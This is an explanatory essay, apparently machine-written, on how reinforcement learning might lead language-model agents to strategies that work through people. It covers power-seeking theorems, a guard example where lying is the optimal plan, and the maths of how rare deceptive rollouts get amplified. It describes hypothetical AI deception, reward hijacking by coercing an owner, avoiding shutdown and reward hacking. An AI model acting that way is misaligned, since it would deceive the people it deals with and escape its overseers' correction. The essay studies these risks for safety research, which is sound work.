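# Closed simulators, open-world language models and the instrumental strategies reinforcement learning can reach

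## What a simulator allows and what a pretrained model knows

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to high numbers more frequent. Much of the early work took place in video games and small artificial worlds, where the program began with no knowledge. AI companies now apply the method to language models, which have already learned from a great deal of human writing before this training begins and can act through software tools. The change matters for *instrumental strategies*, such as gathering resources or obtaining access, which an agent pursues because they help it reach some other goal. An agent in a game can find only the strategies that the game contains, but the limits on a language model are less obvious.

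*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a small artificial world with two rooms, a locked door between them and a key in the room where the agent starts. The agent can take only five actions, which are going forward, turning left, turning right, picking up the key and opening the door. It can pick up the key only from the few positions directly in front of it, and it can open the door only in the one state where it holds the key and faces the door. It cannot ask for help, because the world has no action for asking and nobody to ask.

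By contrast, the agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) were language models, each running around the clock on its own virtual machine. Each had an email account, a chat channel to its human owner and unrestricted access to a shell, a text terminal for giving a computer commands. The agents could install software and edit the files containing their own operating instructions. If such an agent needs figures from a database that rejects its password, it can search the disk for a stored password or look for a flaw in the database software. It can also write to the administrator to ask for access, or falsely claim that its owner has approved the access. Nobody had to program these last two options, because the agent can already write ordinary sentences and send email.

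### States, actions and rewards

The same five terms describe both agents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains them with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current situation, here the temperature. An *action* is something the agent can do next, here switching the heater on or off. The *transition* is the rule for how the state then changes, here how fast the room warms or cools, which the thermostat does not control. The *reward* is the score, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually expressed as probabilities. The thermostat starts with a random policy, so the temperature swings wildly until training has favoured the choices that keep it near 70°F.

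A *gridworld* is a simple setting for studying moving agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) compares it to a chessboard on which the agent always occupies one cell. The paper's grids are at most ten cells by ten. The agent can move in four directions and stays in place if a wall blocks it. In several of the grids, it gains 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point for every step.

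One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*. Lambert writes its probability as a product:

$$P(\text{rollout})=P(\text{start})\times\prod_{\text{steps}}\big[\,P(\text{action})\times P(\text{next state})\,\big]$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and ∏ means that the bracket is multiplied in once for every step. Inside the bracket, P(action) is the probability that the policy picks that action in the current state, and P(next state) is the probability that the environment then moves to a particular new state. If either probability is zero at any step, the whole rollout is impossible. A strategy can therefore be absent from training because the policy never picks an action it requires, or because the environment never makes a transition it requires.

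Training raises the expected sum of rewards over the whole rollout, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. An agent can therefore learn steps that bring no reward by themselves. In the key-and-door world of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent receives a reward only for reaching the goal, not for collecting the key or unlocking the door. Fetching the key is a simple instrumental strategy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyzes this kind of strategy mathematically, in terms of the options that an action keeps open.

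### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model goes through several stages of training. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text and does little else. In Lambert's example, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. *Fine-tuning on examples* trains the model on the same prediction task, but with instructions paired with good answers, until it reliably answers questions.

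Reinforcement usually comes after that, in two main forms. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and that model's score becomes the reward. In reinforcement with *verifiers*, the reward depends on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, a model with an openly documented recipe, was trained with about a million examples for fine-tuning, about a million pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and only some 10,000 prompts for the verifier stage. Later recipes, starting with that of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, made the verifier stage far larger.

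Lambert also lists differences between human-feedback training and classical reinforcement learning. A classical policy starts out random, whereas a language model's policy starts as the pretrained model, with all its existing abilities. Transitions mostly disappear, since the entire rollout is one prompt and one answer. (They return with agents, because each command produces output that the next command depends on.) Designers also commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, to stop the optimization from drifting too far. Where they use this penalty, the model's earlier tendencies continue to influence its behavior after reinforcement.

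### Closed simulators and open worlds

A *closed simulator* is a training environment whose program fixes every action, every consequence and every other party. Those parties can include simple stand-ins for people. In a gridworld from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), a human paces back and forth while the agent chooses between moving in one of four directions and doing nothing. If the agent bumps into the human, the program removes the human from the grid. In an environment from Leike and colleagues, the supervisor is a random variable, present in half of the episodes, and one tile carries a punishment only when the supervisor is present. An agent could learn to steer around the human, or to cross the tile when the supervisor is absent, but it could not persuade either of them to do anything, because neither has beliefs to change.

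An *open world* is a setting where actions reach real people, software or institutions that the designer did not program. A setting can be open even if its agents run on isolated machines. Shapira and colleagues kept their agents on virtual machines, away from anyone's personal computer, but twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, and the researchers' replies were unscripted. A *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment with limited files, tools and network access, is harder to classify. Its operating system is real software, and no designer has listed every consequence of acting in it, but the sandbox may contain no people.

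### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

A *human-involving strategy* is an instrumental strategy that works by changing what a person believes, wants or does. The category includes both the honest and the dishonest email to the database administrator, so it needs dividing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for doing so.

The first is *incentive*. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training, and it has an incentive to influence a person if its actions can affect its reward through that person's behaviour or state of mind. The system may still never act on the incentive, for instance because it had too little training or capacity. Carroll and colleagues therefore add the criterion of *intent*, which a system meets if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about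 how the behaviour affects some objective. This criterion separates systematic patterns from accidents of exploration, and makes no claim about minds or moral status.

*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* is the most contested of the four, because it depends on how the person would otherwise have fared and on which changes count as bad. For example, a new default on an organ-donor form can change many people's decisions without them thinking about it, and plenty of observers would call the result a benefit.

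Carroll and colleagues do not give a single agreed definition of manipulation, but they distinguish it from other kinds of influence mainly by whether it is covert. Influence that a person knows about is *persuasion* if they meaningfully assent to it and *coercion* if they do not. *Manipulation* is influence that is at least partly hidden from its target. *Deception* is the special case in which the deceiver intends someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Neither manipulation nor deception requires a lie. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can truthfully bring up recent crashes.

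In the database example, the agent persuades the administrator if it gives honest reasons and the administrator weighs them and grants access. The invented approval is deception. An agent that timed a truthful request for the end of a shift, because tired administrators read less carefully, would be manipulating the administrator without causing any false belief.

### Four conditions for reinforcement

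Reinforcement can strengthen a strategy directly only if the strategy is possible in the environment, the model tries it in some rollout, it works there, and the reward goes up as a result. A strategy is *reachable* if it meets all four conditions within a realistic amount of training. Reinforcement can also affect strategies indirectly, because the same network produces all of a model's behaviour and reinforcing one habit can change others that were never rewarded.

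For the gridworld agent, fetching the key meets the conditions, though not easily. The program includes the necessary actions, they work by construction, and the agent gets the reward when it reaches the goal. The difficulty is in trying the strategy, since a random policy has to happen upon a long sequence of correct moves before it gets any reward. Getting somebody else to open the door fails the conditions because it is impossible in that world, even though the reward rule allows any route to the goal.

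The language-model agent is in nearly the reverse position. It has an email account, so it can ask the administrator for access, and it will probably do so now and then because such requests are common in the writing it learned from. How often it must ask for reinforcement learning to pick up the strategy depends on how many attempts are sampled. Whether asking works depends on who receives the email. A working administrator may answer, but in a training copy of the same office the message may go to a program that discards it.

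Reward depends on what the verifier checks. A verifier that checks only the final figures gives the same reward for an honest request, a password found on the disk and an invented approval. One that also checks the correspondence can withhold the reward when the approval was invented. *Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about training environments for a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, and consistently heard that robustness against reward hacking was the most important mark of quality.

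### Three meanings of "the simulator was the bound"

Agents trained from scratch never deceived or persuaded a person. Attributing this to the simulator's limits could mean that the necessary action was missing, that the agent had no concept of the strategy, or that nothing rewarded it. These explanations predict different behavior if the simulator changes.

A designer could give the gridworld agent a sixth action, which sends a message, and add a second character who opens the door on receiving the right one. But the agent does not know what a message is, or that the other character might want something, so it has to find the right message by blind trial and error, as it does the key. If the agent understood all this but the door was open from the start, the message would make no difference to the score, and training would not favour it. A mailbox that nobody reads is closer to a missing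 action, because nothing the agent writes has any effect in the program.

Pretraining by itself supplies only the concept. Someone has to connect an email account before the model can send email, and whoever writes the grader determines what is rewarded. Reinforcement can teach a model to deceive only if all four conditions hold, but people often argue that it will just because the model knows how people deceive each other.

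### Two opposed answers

One view is that pretraining removes the limit a closed simulator places on strategies, because a pretrained model's knowledge of people, institutions, money and software lets reinforcement learning find and strengthen strategies that work through people. Carroll and colleagues point out that pretraining data, such as novels, contain manipulation, that it is difficult to filter out because it can be subtle, and that models may reproduce it when a prompt calls for it. On this view, reinforcement learning only has to make persuasion or deception more frequent in a model that can already produce them, whereas in a gridworld it would have to discover them from random moves. Text is also an unusually general kind of action. A model given an email tool for scheduling meetings can also use it to flatter people or make false excuses, even if the designer never listed those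 uses.

The opposing view is that training environments restore the bound. According to *The Training Grounds* (2026), a taxonomy of environments for language-model agents, the environment "actually determines what the agent can learn to do". Barber and Denain describe environments such as a copy of Airbnb in which the agent looks for the cheapest two-bedroom listing, and a copy of Excel in which it builds a table and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Charm would not raise the agent's score in either one. They add that common training algorithms have no signal to learn from if every attempt at a task receives the same score. Training would therefore not favor a persuasive message over no message if the score stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that designers can remove an incentive to influence people by changing the available actions so that none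 of them affect those people.

The second answer is strongest for tasks like the spreadsheet and weaker when training includes someone to talk to. Barber and Denain report a growing interest in environments with several turns of conversation between agent and user. The user can be a *simulated interlocutor*, a program (usually another language model) that plays a customer or an opponent. Unlike a wall in a gridworld, this program can accept a false excuse, which makes the excuse effective. If the grader then rewards the outcome, all four conditions hold even though no real person took part. This doesn't establish whether the excuse would also work on a human administrator.

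## What the power-seeking theorems say when the set of actions changes

Some things are useful for almost any goal, unlike a key, which opens only a particular door. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would tend to pursue such things whatever they ultimately wanted, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot that cares only about fetching coffee still has a reason to survive, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates, which include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, gathering resources and information, and keeping options open. He treats most of these as forms of power.

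Bostrom's version makes one claim about what is useful to an agent and another about what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that each claim needs its own defence. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Power can likewise be useful to an agent that does not pursue it.

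Several researchers have tried to turn the informal argument into mathematics. An early model, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), divides the world into regions. As Tarsney describes it, the agent allocates resources among the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and how resources produce more resources. The agent can do only what those rules allow.

### A definition of power

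Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with a more general kind of world. They fix a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and the transition rules, but leave the reward open. They then ask what the best policy would be under many different reward functions. A state gives the agent power to the extent that the agent could do well from there on average:

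$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\,\big]$$

γ is the discount factor, R is a reward function that gives every state a number, and V\* is the highest discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from state s. 𝔼 is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

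Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and collects the same reward r at every step. The bracket then equals γr/(1−γ). Multiplying it by the fraction leaves r, which averages 1/2. If the agent can instead stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, it picks the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three such states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

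POWER therefore depends on where the agent can get to, not on how it gets there. A room the agent can enter by lying to someone adds as much to its POWER as a room it can enter with a key, if both take equally long.

### Counting reward functions

The central argument works by swapping rewards between outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which going left means immediate death and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four.

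The exact values do not matter. Whenever death has the highest value, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's makes going right the best choice. Each assignment of values that makes death the best outcome therefore has two counterparts that make survival best.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and the part behind one action contains a copy of the part behind the other, plus more. Then, for any reward function, among the swapped versions that make one action better than the other, at least half make the action with more options better. A related theorem, for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, compares the sets of states where the agent could settle. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, because a shut-down agent can settle in only one state, while staying alive in the full game of Pac-Man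 leaves thousands of possibilities open.

An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a small world in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. When rewards are random, the action leading to more POWER is optimal only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues attribute this kind of mismatch to the difference between a mean and a median. Large gains under a few reward functions can raise POWER, but each reward function counts only once when actions are compared.

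All of these results vary the reward while keeping the actions and transitions the same. Turner and colleagues write that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". In their model, the transition rules determine what is possible. For example, a Pac-Man player cannot negotiate with a ghost under any reward function, because the game has no action for it.

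The theorems also largely leave out other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents. Tarsney describes a case in which it takes away none. If friends are ordering pizza and everyone would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings.

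### A key, a door and a guard

A person can become part of the best plan when the available actions change, even if the reward stays the same. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for passing through a locked door, and its discount factor is 0.9. It can force the door, which works immediately with probability 0.2 and otherwise ends the episode, or fetch a key, which always works but delays the reward by two steps. Forcing the door is worth 0.2 and fetching the key is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the best plan is to gather a resource, the key.

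Now the example also has a guard who can open the door immediately. An honest request works with probability 0.6, while a lie, such as a claim that the agent's owner has approved the visit, works with probability 0.9.

| Plan | No guard | Guard | Guard, and lying costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the door | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fetch the key | **0.81** | 0.81 | **0.81** |
| Ask honestly | not available | 0.60 | 0.60 |
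| Lie | not available | **0.90** | 0.80 |

The best plan changes from gathering a resource to deceiving a person, although the reward for passing through the door is the same as before. A penalty above 0.09 on every lie makes fetching the key the best plan again. If the designer can penalize only the lies that the guard sees through, the penalty has to exceed 0.9, because it applies to only one attempt in ten. Fetching the key would also be best, without any penalty, if the guard were suspicious enough that lies worked less than 81 percent of the time.

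A person's presence does not in itself favour deception. If the guard responded only to honest requests, the agent would still do best to fetch the key. If fetching the key delayed the reward by five steps, that plan's value would fall to about 0.59, and a penalty above 0.3 on lying would then make asking honestly the best plan. A crowbar that opened the door immediately with probability 0.95 would beat all the other plans, including lying.

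Adding actions cannot lower the best attainable value if everything else stays the same, because the agent can ignore the new actions. Tarsney uses the same step in one of his proofs, where enlarging a set of options cannot reduce its highest expected utility. The condition is needed because a guard who also confiscated the key would make the agent worse off. But the strategy that attains the best value can change completely even when that value barely rises.

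In the table, lying is an action with a known chance of success, and the agent doesn't need to know what a lie is for the calculation to work. Giving the agent an email account adds every message it could write to its set of actions, and a designer cannot assign each one a probability of success in advance. The designer may therefore not know which plan is best under the reward they have chosen.

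### When the reward comes from a person

New actions can also let an agent affect its own reward. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), Russell points out that in a real reinforcement learning problem the rewards come from the environment, and concludes that the agent hijacks the mechanism that generates them. In an ordinary gridworld, the code that computes the score lies outside the grid, where the agent's moves can't affect it. But when a person gives the reward, an agent that can influence that person can influence its score.

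Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), on Russell's *Human Compatible*, describes a robot that is rewarded when it hears its owner thank it for completing a task. A weak robot may have no better way to get the reward than doing the task. A stronger one could threaten the owner with a gun until the owner had thanked it a million times. Both robots have the same reward rule, but the stronger one has more effective actions, so its best plan is to coerce the owner instead of doing the task. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes an extreme case, in which an agent far more capable than those of 2020 neutralizes everyone who could interfere and secures the maximum reward for the rest of its lifetime.

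Russell's proposed remedy is to treat a reward signal as information about what the person wants. A robot that does this gains nothing by forcing someone to say "thank you", because forced thanks carry no information about whether the robot did well.

The hijacking argument applies to agents that aim at the reward signal. Turner and Tadepalli caution that training need not produce such agents. Rewards modify the policy during training, but they do not guarantee that it will maximize reward in unfamiliar situations. For example, a robot trained with thanks for taking out the rubbish might simply acquire the habit of doing so.

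### Agents that are not optimal

Learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, which limits what the original theorems can predict. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition called *retargetability*. For example, a training procedure is retargetable if, whenever it produces agents that stay in one room, swapping some of the rewards would make it produce agents that leave. If there are many more outcomes outside the room than inside, and the procedure responds to rewards for the outcomes outside, most reward settings produce agents that leave.

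A procedure can satisfy the condition without being good at maximizing anything. One that picks a final outcome at random satisfies it trivially, since most outcomes lie outside. A procedure that always produces the same outcome, regardless of the reward, does not satisfy it.

Their main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure in a temple. The player has five actions, moving in one of four directions or jumping. Far more game screens are possible after leaving the first room than before, because the player can visit other rooms and carry more combinations of items. An ideal planner that could reach any of these screens would therefore leave the room under most reward functions.

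Whether a learning algorithm does the same depends on how well it explores. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards that give each type of item a fixed value. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, does not leave the first room under any of these rewards, so swapping the values makes no difference. They then consider an algorithm that can also explore the next three rooms, which contain a sword. The trained agent stays and takes the key in the first room if the key is worth more than the sword, and leaves to get the sword if the values are swapped. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for difficult exploration, can probably discover many more combinations of items, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable still.

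They speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful training method has to be able to produce agents for many different tasks. This is their best reply to the complaint that the theorems concern only optimal policies. It also means the result depends on exploration. They note that if an agent cannot get out of the first room, rewards from outside can never affect what it learns. Likewise, if an agent never tries lying to the guard, the reward for that lie can never affect what it learns.

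### Do most possible goals matter?

Retargetability still relies on counting reward functions, and Thorstad argues that such counts are of little use in predicting how a particular agent will behave. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who prefers robbery, but does not show that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of swapped value functions that favour a crime, but does not make him much more likely to commit one.

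The objection applies directly to agents with large sets of actions. A language model with an email account has many more ways to deceive people than a gridworld agent, but the number of ways is not evidence that it will use them. One would also need to know how training shapes the model's goals and habits, which Turner and colleagues leave out of their theorems. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may still be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

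Thorstad also argues that the counts depend on how someone divides the world into states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. A defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. But then the number of states is not what matters, and the fact that shutdown is a single state does not show that agents will avoid it.

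The key and sword example suggests a partial answer. In it, Turner and Tadepalli count the different ways of valuing items, so thousands of screens showing the same items do not count thousands of times. This count is harder to inflate, but making it requires knowing which differences the reward depends on.

Tarsney defends a more modest form of instrumental convergence. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility but whose goals are unknown, and treats every outcome as equally likely to be the one it values most. If one situation offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power.

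He proves this with a choice between two options. When there are four possible outcomes, the agent can either rule out one of them, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each, or raise one to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster should rule out the disaster, since this raises its chance of a good result from 5/6 to 1. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should raise that outcome, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. One cannot predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost anything is attractive under nearly all goals.

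Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he allows that they may be averse to certain kinds of action. In the guard example, an aversion to lying worth more than 0.09 would have the same effect as the designer's penalty. Thorstad gives a reason to expect some such aversions in language models. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Pretraining evidently supplies moral concepts as well as knowledge of how people deceive each other. However, a reply in a conversation is weak evidence of how a model would act after reinforcement that rewarded only the cure.

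Much of Thorstad's criticism concerns the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Lying to a guard requires far less power. The guard example also doesn't depend on random goals, since a designer might really write a reward of 1 for reaching the other side of the door, regardless of how the agent got there. The objection that an optimal policy may differ from a trained one still applies, because the table's values for lying assume the agent already knows how well lying works.

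## How likely reinforcement is to find a strategy

Lying to the guard was the best plan in a calculation that already included the lie's chance of success. But a model in training can learn that chance only by lying. How likely reinforcement is to find the strategy therefore depends heavily on its *starting rate*, the share of rollouts that use it before reinforcement begins.

### Learning from samples

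Developers mostly reinforce language models with *policy-gradient* methods. After each batch of scored rollouts, the training program adjusts the network's parameters in this direction:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

J is the expected reward, and ∇J is the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise J fastest. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. For a language model, the action is the next token and the state is all the text so far. A is the *advantage*, which is how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout, including the useless ones, and a negative advantage lowers it.

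The average 𝔼 covers rollouts from the current model, and the training program estimates it from the batch. A strategy that appears in no rollout contributes nothing to the estimate, however well it would have worked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that these methods learn only from samples the current model generates.

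A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) computes the advantage by comparing several answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Groups typically contain 8 or 16 rollouts, according to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from verifiers.) Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds and earns 1, while the other 15 earn 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. If half the group succeeded, each success would get an advantage of only 1. If all 16 failed, every advantage would be zero.

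Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, saw the effect of all-failure groups in a small training run on physics problems, where reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it. An algorithm can still learn from such a group if it gives each failure a fixed negative score instead of comparing failures with one another. Since probabilities sum to one, making the sampled failures less likely makes other answers more likely, possibly including a correct one that the model has not yet produced, but it doesn't specifically favor the correct answer.

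### The wait for a first success

An agent that picks uniformly among 18 actions produces a given sequence of 20 steps with probability 18⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁵. At a billion attempts per second, it would take about 400 million years on average to produce it. Most games are easier than this because many sequences succeed and partial progress often earns points.

A pretrained model doesn't start by choosing uniformly among actions. Suppose it invents an approval in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, and each update uses 4,096 rollouts (16 for each of 256 prompts). On average, each update then includes 0.4 invented approvals. The chance of at least one is 34 percent in a single update and 98 percent in ten, if the rate stays the same. Training is therefore likely to encounter a behaviour that a person reading a few hundred transcripts would probably never see.

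Longer plans are harder to find because every step has to go right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the multiplicative barrier, since the probability of success falls exponentially with the length of a chain of reasoning. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes the chain about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier tasks raises each step to 90 percent, it completes the chain 35 percent of the time. The paper concludes that models reach previously inaccessible solutions by improving steps they can already perform. An elaborate deception could likewise become reachable after training on ordinary tasks that use the same steps, such as finding out who approves requests and writing a convincing email.

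### How fast a rare strategy grows

Finding a strategy once does not make it common. Suppose a model has a score for each of two strategies, and a function called the *softmax* turns these scores into probabilities. The first strategy has probability p and earns D more reward on average than the second. Under the plain policy gradient, the first strategy's score rises at the rate p(1−p)D and the second's falls at the same rate. The difference between the scores equals the *log-odds*, ln[p/(1−p)], which therefore grows at

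$$2p(1-p)D.$$

When p is 1 in 10,000, this is only about 0.0002D. The strategy grows slowly because it contributes to so few rollouts.

The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities instead of the change in the scores. In this example, this divides the growth rate of the log-odds by 2p(1−p), so they grow at a constant rate D. Going from a probability of 1 in 10,000 to one half raises the log-odds from −9.2 to 0, which takes 9.2/D units of time under the natural gradient and about 5,000/D under the plain one.

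A unit of time depends on the step size, which designers set separately for each algorithm, so the two numbers do not directly compare how much training each method needs. The effect of the starting rate on each number is more informative. If the strategy starts at 1 in 100 million, the natural gradient needs 18.4/D units, twice as many as before, while the plain gradient needs about 50 million/D, ten thousand times as many as before. These figures also assume exact averages. With real samples, neither method can respond to the strategy's reward until the strategy has appeared in a sample.

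GRPO falls between the two. If the rare strategy always earns 1 and the common one always earns 0, groups of 16 make the rare strategy's probability grow 3.9 times as fast early on as it does under the plain gradient, and it reaches one half after about 1,300 units instead of 5,000. Other details of the algorithm also affect the speed. PPO, which GRPO is derived from, removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has risen by a set fraction within an update. If that fraction is 20 percent, a token starting at 1 in 10,000 would need roughly 47 successful updates to reach one half.

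The size of D depends on what else the model can do. Lying to the guard was worth 0.90 and fetching the key 0.81, so D is only 0.09 for a model that already fetches the key. At that value, the plain gradient would take about 56,000 units and the natural gradient about 102.

A common strategy can also crowd out a better one that is rare. Suppose a model asks the guard honestly in half its rollouts, lies in 1 of 10,000, and does something useless in the rest. Asking honestly works with probability 0.6, and lying works with probability 0.9. Under the plain gradient, the probability of asking honestly grows much faster because the model does it so often. By the time the model asks honestly in 99 percent of rollouts, it lies in only about 1 in 50,000, even though lying works more often.

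*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, using one family of models and two benchmarks. Reinforcement helped when a model's most frequent answer was correct, but it could eliminate rare correct answers. An honest method that already works well gives some protection against strategies that involve people, unless training specifically amplifies rare successes.

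### Safety training and the penalty for drifting

Before or during reinforcement learning, companies usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly. This can lower the starting rate of deception. If the rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, then with batches of 4,096 rollouts, a deceptive rollout would appear about once every 24,000 updates, and reinforcement would be unlikely to find the strategy. If the rate falls only tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, a deceptive rollout would still appear about once every 24 updates.

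Ordinary testing cannot distinguish these cases. If a model tells no lies in 1,000 test conversations, it could still lie in as many as 0.3 percent of conversations, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a single batch would contain about 12 lies. The rate can also differ between settings. A model trained to be honest in conversation may lie more often when it is acting as an agent and its task is about to fail.

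The penalty for moving away from the starting model works differently, by limiting how much training can raise the odds of a strategy. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) write the training goal as the reward minus λ times the log-ratio between the new and old probabilities. The best policy under this goal multiplies the odds of a strategy by e^(D/λ). With D equal to 1 and a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, the strategy reaches only 1.5 percent when λ is 0.2, but 69 percent when λ is 0.1. If safety training has first lowered the rate to 1 in 100 million, the strategy stays near 0.02 percent even with the weaker penalty. Safety training and the penalty therefore strengthen each other, provided that the reference model has already had the safety training.

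Designers do not always keep this penalty. Yue and colleagues removed it when they compared algorithms, and Chen and colleagues set it to zero. Some training recipes include the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, a λ of 0.2 allows the model to use the strategy 1.5 percent of the time after the first round and 69 percent after the second, because the second round starts from the 1.5 percent reached in the first.

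### Whether reinforcement adds abilities

These calculations describe how reinforcement amplifies something the model already does. Researchers disagree about whether it can also give the model new abilities, and have tested this mostly on mathematics and programming.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a one percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement taught the model to solve new kinds of problems, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original even when both get many attempts.

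They found the opposite across several families of models and tests in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the starting models solved more once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. In another run, reinforcement raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell.

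A model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain such results. They read the starting model's reasoning on the hardest questions it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They also tested a model trained by *distillation*, which means training on solutions written by a stronger model. It stayed well ahead of its starting model even with many attempts. They think current reinforcement mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

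Liu and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic, arguing in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement expands what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues, who include four of the eight *ProRL* authors, then tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

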